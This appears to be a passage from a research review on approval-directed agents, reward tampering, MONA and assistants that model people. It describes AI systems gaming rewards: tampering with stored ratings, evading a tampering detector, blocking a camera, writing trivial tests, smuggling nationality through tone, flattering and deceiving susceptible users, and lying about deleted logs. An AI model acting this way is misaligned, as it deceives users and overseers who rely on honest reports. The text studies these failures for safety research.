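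The obvious objection is that this doesn't specify what the agent computes. The designers still have to define the steps, obtain ratings for them, and explain how the agent finds a well-rated step. If it searches for the step with the highest predicted rating, it will instead select steps whose ratings it has overestimated. The same problem then recurs at the level of individual steps, and the designers can't keep moving it to lower levels indefinitely.

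A search can also select errors unintentionally. Arthur might repeatedly estimate the rating of the next action and keep that action if its estimate is the highest so far. Hugh would probably approve of both steps, but after 1,000 actions, Arthur would still overestimate the rating of the action he kept by 0.32. Internal approval could rule out a deliberate attempt to exploit Hugh's mistakes, but this overestimate would occur without one.

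Hugh might approve of a more cautious search if he understood the problem. For instance, Arthur could subtract twice the standard error from every prediction before comparing them. That would reduce the chance of picking one of the ten strange actions from 39% to about 0.2%. But to do this, Arthur needs a good model of where his predictions about Hugh are unreliable, which is different from a more detailed model of Hugh.

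### Judging the plan now or the result later

So far we have assumed that the operator's judgement stays fixed while the agent searches. An agent that acts in the world can change that judgement. In 2018, the alignment researcher Abram Demski drew a distinction that shows when an agent would have a reason to do so.

He began with agents that have a utility function. If an agent tries to make its utility function output a high number, it can succeed by editing the function. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments that stimulated the brain's reward centres with electrodes. An agent that uses its current function to evaluate each plan avoids the problem, since the current function sees no value in the edit. Demski called this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the score comes from a person, because the agent can then raise it by deceiving or manipulating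 that person. The analogous solution is to have the person as he is now evaluate the plan:

future evaluation: choose the a that maximises E[the rating the operator gives after a]

present evaluation: choose the a that maximises the rating the operator would give to a now

An agent might consider deleting the logs on the server and falsely telling its operator that it has a backup. The operator may rate the work 0.95 tomorrow if he believes this, but he might rate it 0.05 today if he heard the whole plan, including the lie. Both predictions can be accurate, and the agent's design determines which one it acts on.

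Christiano intended something like the second rule. In *Approval directed agents*, he says that an Arthur who learns from Hugh's ratings "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". This could easily fail, because Arthur's predictions depend on what he expects himself to do. If Arthur expected to deceive Hugh, he might also expect the deceived Hugh to approve, which would make the deception look like a good choice. The designers therefore have to specify that the rating comes from a Hugh unaffected by the action.

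Even then, if a real person provides the ratings, they have to see a description of the action, and just seeing it could distort their judgement. On Arbital, Christiano acknowledged that some safety researchers consider this reason enough to reject the approach.

In 2026, Steven Byrnes built on Demski's version by comparing it with human pride, in which an imagined mentor rejects a dishonest plan as soon as a person thinks of it. He attributes this pride to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward", and he thinks some people act on their self-image as honest people even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it.

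Building this into a machine runs into the ability limit again, and no real supervisor could evaluate every plan. A person considers several plans a second, and a useful AI system would consider far more, in a form its supervisor might not be able to read. The system therefore needs a learned stand-in for the supervisor, whose judgments will sometimes differ from the supervisor's own. Byrnes does not claim to have solved either problem.

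Evaluating plans in the present removes the agent's reason to deceive the real supervisor, but the agent still compares a great many plans using an imperfect model of him. The search can again select for the model's errors, so the agent may settle on a plan that the model wrongly predicts he would approve. The comparison with people is only somewhat reassuring, because someone who keeps following an imagined mentor against everybody's advice may be admirably honest or may have misunderstood the mentor.

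### Separating the feedback from the action

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested one way to keep an agent's actions from influencing its ratings. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks for a rating of the other. It learns only from that rating.

Suppose a button adds 10 to the agent's next rating. The operator rates working 1 and pressing the button 0. An agent that gets ratings for what it has just done will record 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose the ratings are decoupled and the agent currently presses the button 30% of the time. The button adds 3 on average to every rating, whichever action the agent asked about. The agent records an average of 4 for working and 3 for pressing, so it learns to work.

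Uesato and colleagues proved that decoupling works when tampering shifts the ratings of all actions equally. They then tested it in a simulated 3D world where an avatar collects apples. The simulation stored each reward or rating as the distance between two blocks that the avatar could push. An episode counted as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
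|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from rewards it cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

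Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The better decoupled agent tampered as much as the baseline agent in the last row, which had nothing to gain from tampering.

Much of the improvement came simply from using approval. The agents in the third and fifth rows considered only the rating of their next action, so they did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they happened to pass them. The detector did not help because the agent learned to evade it, tampering without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

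Each result is an average of only two training runs. The approval also came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the experiment tested whether an agent corrupts a good rater's ratings, not whether it exploits a bad rater's mistakes. People are also unlikely to meet the condition in the proof. If an agent persuades its operator that logs are worthless, he will rate deleting them more highly, but not compressing them, and asking him about a separately drawn action won't cancel that out.

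### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted raters

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the other half of this approach. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They separate reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want, into single-step and multi-step kinds. In the multi-step kind, an early action makes a later reward easier to get. Their method tries to remove the agent's reason to take such early actions:

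ordinary reinforcement learning: choose the a that maximises r(s, a) + E[later rewards]

MONA: choose the a that maximises r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. If a step helps later in a way the overseer doesn't foresee, the agent gets no credit for that benefit during training.

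In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate tests of whether the code solved the problem. Both methods used the same ratings, and the pattern held across ten runs of each.

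The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent's task was to summarise an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide whether to lend, using only that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Agents with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor rarely penalised their summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' performance fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing it did not affect their performance.

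In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent could score twice by blocking the camera first. Agents that optimised over long horizons blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not. Farquhar and colleagues also added noise to the approval. Even when the noise was large, they could find a horizon at which the agent did the task properly, though it had to be longer than one step. This is some evidence that rough predictions of what is useful can be enough.

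### When foresight makes approval less safe

Whether an agent hacks its approval signal also depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rater's opinion of the summary with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. This measures the summary's usefulness more accurately, but the hacking returned. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the fixed copy responded to that tone. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens.

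In his interview with Lindner, Filan argued that an overseer will approve an odd step that earns a high reward through a trick only if they foresee the reward but miss the trick. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the step, and one who sees both will reject it. Lindner thought this combination of foresight and blindness unlikely in a person, but agreed that a prediction market, for example, could have it. An approval predictor that forecasts results very well but explains them poorly could therefore be more dangerous than one that is mediocre at both.

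Filan also raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who imagines where an action will lead can be fooled by the imagined outcome, just as he can by a real one. Filan recalled an example in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves because he can tell that the book will sell, but doesn't realise that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that such a policy could score perfectly under MONA, but argued that training is unlikely to find it, because the early steps usually look strange and score slightly worse than honest ones.

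This argument depends on the rater disliking the early steps at least a little. Filan asked why the MONA agent in the programming task did not also write trivial tests, since they were equally correct. Lindner suspected that the rating model scored more thorough tests higher, although its instructions did not ask for this. He considered this realistic, because a human rater would also find trivial tests odd. If so, the result depends on the rater judging tests better than its instructions required.

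### What the restriction costs

A MONA agent gives up good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate, along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, but it proved to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient.

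Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated the drawback. The commentators found the move unusual but did not dismiss it, and Lee thought about it for a long time. Filan added that a strong player might see the point of other surprising moves after looking ten moves ahead. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected the program could become much better than its judge, because people can recognise good ideas they would not have had. For example, he finds research proposals much easier to assess than to write.

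Nobody seems to have measured this drawback in a realistic task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took a small step towards this by testing learned approval. He replaced the perfect approval in the grid world with two simple classifiers, one predicting whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to the hack. The reward was the difference between their outputs.

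| Agent | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original researchers' published data. In the third, the agent did neither in nearly 90% of episodes. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the zero is weak evidence of safety. He trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of his results come from a single run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

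### Agents trained on users' ratings

MONA does not address single-step reward hacking, as Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly. Their main example is sycophancy, in which an assistant tells people what they want to hear. Lindner pointed out that developers who train assistants on human ratings already do something close to MONA, because they usually optimise one response at a time. An assistant can therefore learn to flatter people without any long-term plan. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists sycophancy and a bias towards long answers among the known results of exploiting an imperfect reward model.

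In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when developers train language models directly on users' approval. They used simulated users, some of whom would give good ratings to manipulative or deceptive responses. The models reliably learned to produce such responses. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate or deceive them while behaving well towards everybody else. An average over all users would hardly have shown the problem. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad responses, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

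On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the update had made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

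The simulated study isolates the effect of training on approval, but language models played the users. The OpenAI case involved real people, but the company changed several things at once, so its explanation is an informed judgement rather than an experimental result.

Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulated outcome of the assistant's advice before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues prefer ratings based on foresight, because feedback that depends on outcomes can reward whatever produced them and so bring back multi-step hacking, as it did in the loan task. However, raters are easier to flatter when they don't see outcomes.

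### Was the model of the operator at fault?

One way to find out why an agent fails is to ask whether a more accurate predictor of the same ratings would have helped. It would have in the example with 1,000 equally good actions, where halving the standard error halves the average overestimate, from 0.32 to 0.16. So the agent in that example fails because it has a poor model of its operator.

In the study by Williams and colleagues, greater accuracy would probably have made the manipulation worse. The trained models distinguished the susceptible users from the rest and responded to each group in a way that earned approval. A cruder model that treated all users alike would also have needed approval from the other 98%, so training would have rewarded manipulation less. Christiano expected even a vague understanding of people to include the knowledge that they don't want the agent to manipulate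 them. The models may well have contained that knowledge, but training rewarded good ratings whether or not the models used it.

The GPT-4o update is harder to classify. Users' thumbs-up ratings may have predicted quite well what people would like at the moment of reading, but they were a worse guide to what the same people would say after a week of flattery or after acting on bad advice. The ratings were therefore a poor model of the considered approval that Christiano had in mind, and collecting more of them would not have improved it.

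OpenAI had some evidence of the second kind. Before the release, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations did not measure sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. The company later said this was the wrong decision.

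## Do assistants with an explicit model of the person help more?

An agent that knows a lot about its operator should be better at helping him, though it may also be better at manipulating him. Researchers have tested whether such knowledge makes an agent more helpful mostly in cooperative video games, where they can measure how much the pair gets done, and more recently with language models. Most of these experiments use an act predictor, and few give the assistant an explicit model of what the person wants.

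### Cooking with a stranger

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it, and both get the same reward. Some agents had trained only with copies of themselves or with other agents. Another had trained with a model of human play, which the researchers made from recorded games by behavioural cloning.

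The clone predicts a person's acts, and this agent needs it only as a training partner. After training, the agent follows its policy, so anything it has learnt about people is implicit in that policy.

Having an agent practise with copies of itself works well in competitive games, where an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes it easier to win. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players. For example, some agents that had practised this way used only the top pot, and would stand waiting for soup from it while the human filled the bottom one.

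Carroll and colleagues then paired their agents with 60 people in five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the clone scored significantly higher overall, leading in three kitchens and about matching the best of the others in the other two. The researchers suspected that it did less well in some kitchens because the clone was a poor model of people there.

In simulation, a clone also served as the assistant, which made it an imitation-based agent. It generally did better than the agents that had practised with themselves, but worse than the agent that had practised with a clone. A planning agent that consulted an act predictor before every move was more fragile. It did well when the predictor was an exact model of its simulated partner, but got stuck in loops when the predictor was a clone made from different recordings.

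Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did better without training on any human play. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96. The original agents had settled on different habits, such as which way to go round a counter, and the untrained and half-trained versions stood in for less skilled players.

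In a study with 114 people, those paired with this agent delivered more soup than those paired with any of the other agents, including one that had practised with a model trained to imitate human play. People also preferred working with it, and it used both pots about as evenly as they did. Without the unfinished versions, the agent's average with a simulated human partner fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7.

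These results are compatible. Strouse and colleagues also found that practising with a clone beat practising with oneself. They then compared the clone with a large and deliberately varied group of partners, which Carroll and colleagues had not tried. Their clone was also trained on less data, half of five recorded games per kitchen compared with half of about 16 in the earlier study, so a better clone might have narrowed the gap.

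Carroll and colleagues considered that the clone might help only by exposing the agent to a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but the later result makes it more plausible. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines the two approaches by training a model of possible partners on simulated players, then fine-tuning it on a limited amount of human play.

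Practice with varied partners has a limit that matters more for an assistant. Strouse and colleagues' method requires a known and fixed reward, so their agent never has to work out what its partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes such an agent, which had learnt to make onion soup with partners who differed in skill and habits but all wanted the same soup. When it met a partner who used only tomatoes, it added onions anyway and produced a worthless mixture.

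### Helping to build an unknown house

The experiment in *AssistanceZero* comes closer to testing an explicit preference model. A person builds a house in the game Minecraft, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house, but the assistant doesn't. Both can move around and place or break blocks. The pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each incorrect change. The assistant can't ask questions, so it has to infer the design from what the person builds.

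The assistant has a neural network that reads the history of the game. One part predicts which type of block the blueprint has at each location, which makes it an explicit preference model, though only for a single house. Another part is an act predictor for the person's next move. Two further parts suggest actions and estimate how well the rest of the game will go. The assistant uses them together to plan:

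1. It considers an action, favouring those that the network suggests.
2. It draws the person's next move from the act predictor.
3. It scores both moves using its probabilities for the blueprint.
4. It continues from the resulting position, tries many such sequences, and favours the actions that lead to the best scores.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that a wall continues into the next space and a 20% chance that it should stay empty. Placing a block there has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. If the chance of a wall is only 40%, the expected score is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait or dig the foundations, which requires little knowledge of the design. When the assistant has built the walls too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, it infers the right height and removes the rest.

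The network learns this by practising with a simulated builder. During training, the researchers' program compares the network's guesses with the actual blueprint and corrects them. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that one cannot infer what somebody wants from behaviour alone, because the program has the simulated builder's goal on file, but nobody has a blueprint of a real operator's preferences to train on.

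The main alternative was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. The researchers tested the assistants on new houses, with a simulated builder trained to imitate human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
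| Planning with both predictions | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| The same, with planning turned off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The unmodified PPO assistant learnt to do almost nothing useful, probably because most of its early attempts lost points. To get the better version, the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks, among other changes. They warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant credited only for its own work may gain by preventing the person from working.

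The last row of the table suggests that the explicit model matters mainly during training. With planning turned off, the assistant acts on its policy without using either prediction, and it performs just as well. The policy seems to have implicitly learned the necessary information about builders.

Predicting the blueprint was not enough on its own. When the researchers also trained the best PPO assistant to predict the blueprint, its share of the building work fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. An assistant apparently has to learn to act on the prediction, and planning gives it a way to do so.

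It is unclear how much of the gain comes from modelling the person. The planning assistant trained for 500 rounds, compared with 300 for PPO, and ran 100 simulations before each action. The researchers did not test a planner that predicted only what the builder wants or only what he will do next, so the results don't separate the benefits of the two predictions from each other or from those of the extra computation.

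### How realistic the simulated builder has to be

The researchers compared eight simulated builders for the assistant to practise with. Two simply tried to score as many points as possible. These two built much faster than people and predicted human moves poorly, and the assistants that practised with them did worst.

Clones were much better predictors, but their small mistakes accumulated. After 20 minutes, the clone trained on all the recordings had finished only 71% of a house, while people had finished 95%. The best assistants came from practising with hybrids that used a clone to guide a search for good moves. The hybrid the researchers chose finished 91%.

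This hybrid was slightly worse than the pure clone at predicting a person's next action, so the most accurate predictor was not the best practice partner. Progressing at a human rate may matter more for a simulated builder than getting each move right. The clones were built from only 18 sessions with five people. This gives some support to Christiano's view that rough predictions can be enough, at least for building houses, but the point-maximising builders failed, so some rough models are not good enough.

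### Comparison with imitation, and with real people

The researchers also built two assistants by imitation. The first learnt from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and it acted mainly when it was confident, much like autocomplete in a code editor. They made the second by training the first further to copy an expert human assistant, and tried 540 combinations of settings to find the one that worked best.

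The hybrid builder needed 245 actions alone, and 240 and 241 with these assistants. With the planning assistant it needed 179, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the copy of the expert, with the planning assistant, and with a real expert, in varying order. They rated the copy's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, the planning assistant's at 3.1 and the real expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the planning assistant than alone, and several were impressed that it learnt from corrections.

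This is good evidence that the planning assistant helps real people, but weaker evidence against imitation. The imitating assistant was trained on only nine sessions with the expert, while the planning assistant trained for about eight million simulated steps. An imitator trained on thousands of recordings might have done much better.

The study also had no approval-directed agent. The researchers left out training on human ratings partly because single actions are hard to judge in this game. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and people can't easily say whether a step left helped more than a step up. So the experiment does not show whether an explicit preference model would beat a good approval predictor.

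### Practising conversation with simulated users

When developers reward a language model one reply at a time, a complete draft of an article may score better than a question about its tone, even when asking would lead to a better article. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded replies for their effect on the rest of the conversation:

value of reply m = E[R(whole conversation) | conversation so far, m]

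R combines success at the task, a penalty for length, and another language model's score for qualities such as interactivity. To estimate the expectation, the researchers gave a language model a goal and had it play the user for a few more turns. This simulated user is an act predictor, but it is again used only in training, so the finished assistant has no separate model of the user.

Wu and colleagues compared their assistant with the same underlying model prompted to ask questions. In simulated conversations, one version of their assistant had higher accuracy than the prompted model on hard mathematics problems (16.5% versus 12.5%) and a higher pass rate on programming problems (13% versus 11%). It also scored higher on interactivity when editing documents (92 versus 62), but that is less surprising, since training had rewarded interactivity. In a separate study with 201 people, the assistant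 increased users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, asked how much such results depend on the simulated user. They trained copies of one assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a human user, and another was a language model fine-tuned on messages people had written to chatbots.

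In the human study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns, each time choosing the better of two assistants' replies shown side by side. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the original assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The one trained with the fine-tuned model won 58.1%.

Suh and colleagues followed *CollabLLM*'s protocol for the human study but used a smaller assistant, a different reward and a different training algorithm, so their result is not quite a failure to replicate it. They do show that success with simulated users can be misleading. When tested with the role-playing model it had trained with, their assistant improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, almost the same as the other assistant's 88.7. With the more realistic simulated user, it scored 72.9 and the other assistant scored 82.5. The role-playing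 model was too cooperative and wrote better-organised messages than most people do.

Giving the role-playing model varied personalities and real opening messages helped, but less than training it on human conversations. Using a larger model to play the role made no significant difference. In the kitchen game, by contrast, varied artificial partners had worked better than a clone of human play. This is likely because there are a limited number of ways to carry onions to a pot, so 96 artificial cooks can cover most of what a person might do. People can respond to a draft in far more ways, and made-up personalities may miss common responses.

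Suh and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on the task. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the realistic partner met 12.9 percentage points more of the creative writing requirements than the one trained with the simplest role-playing model. The difference was not significant in mathematics and programming. Success in both depends mostly on getting the right answer, so an assistant has less to gain from knowing how people behave.

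### Asking instead of guessing

An assistant that is unsure what somebody wants can ask, but current language models are not very good at deciding when. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) had three models that handle images and text play a simple game in which they had to identify what a speaker was referring to. The models were told to ask when uncertain, but they often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to turn it into a suitable question.

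*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines a task in which a partner tells a model to place a piece that the model could confuse with another. The researchers had each model state its probabilities for which piece the partner meant, in effect a small explicit model of the partner's wishes. Models working from images asked for clarification more often when these probabilities were more evenly spread, but the probabilities did not predict a model's mistakes well. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the researchers to tell whether they asked at the right moments. When models did ask, they nearly always named the piece causing the confusion, so they seem to be better at wording a question than at deciding to ask it.

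A model of what the person wants is not much use to an assistant that doesn't act on it, as with the PPO assistant that learnt to predict blueprints. Two recent projects try to connect the model to the assistant's actions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game. It describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language, so a person could read this preference model, and it predicts the user's replies with an act predictor. The assistant can then judge a question by how much the answer would improve its help.

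Its designers also deliberately made the assistant's internal model of the user different from the simulated user in the tests. This is a harder test than the simulated comparisons in Minecraft, where the planning assistant worked with the same kind of builder it had practised with.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead hides some of the information in a request from the assistant, but uses it in training and evaluation. In principle, an assistant could learn this way to ask for what is missing without a separate model of the user.

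### Help is not the same as safety

All these experiments measure how much an assistant helps, in soups, blocks, correct answers or satisfied users, but much of the case for explicit preference models is that they should make assistants safer. *AssistanceZero* argues that an assistant in an assistance game has no incentive to deceive, because its reward depends on the person's actual goal and not on their feedback. For example, a hypothetical programming assistant whose reward came from tests the user can't see would gain by fixing bugs the user would never notice.

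This is plausible, but the protection comes from whoever wrote the hidden tests. An assistant with an explicit preference model and a reward based on the user's satisfaction could still gain by hiding a bug.

The experiments also gave assistants little opportunity to misbehave. Each cooking game in the study by Strouse and colleagues lasted one minute. The Minecraft builders could inspect every block, and they wanted to finish a fixed blueprint, so an assistant had nothing to gain by persuading them to want a simpler house. A test of safety would need a fault that the builder can't easily find, such as a missing beam behind a finished wall, and an assistant that scores just as well if the builder never checks for it.
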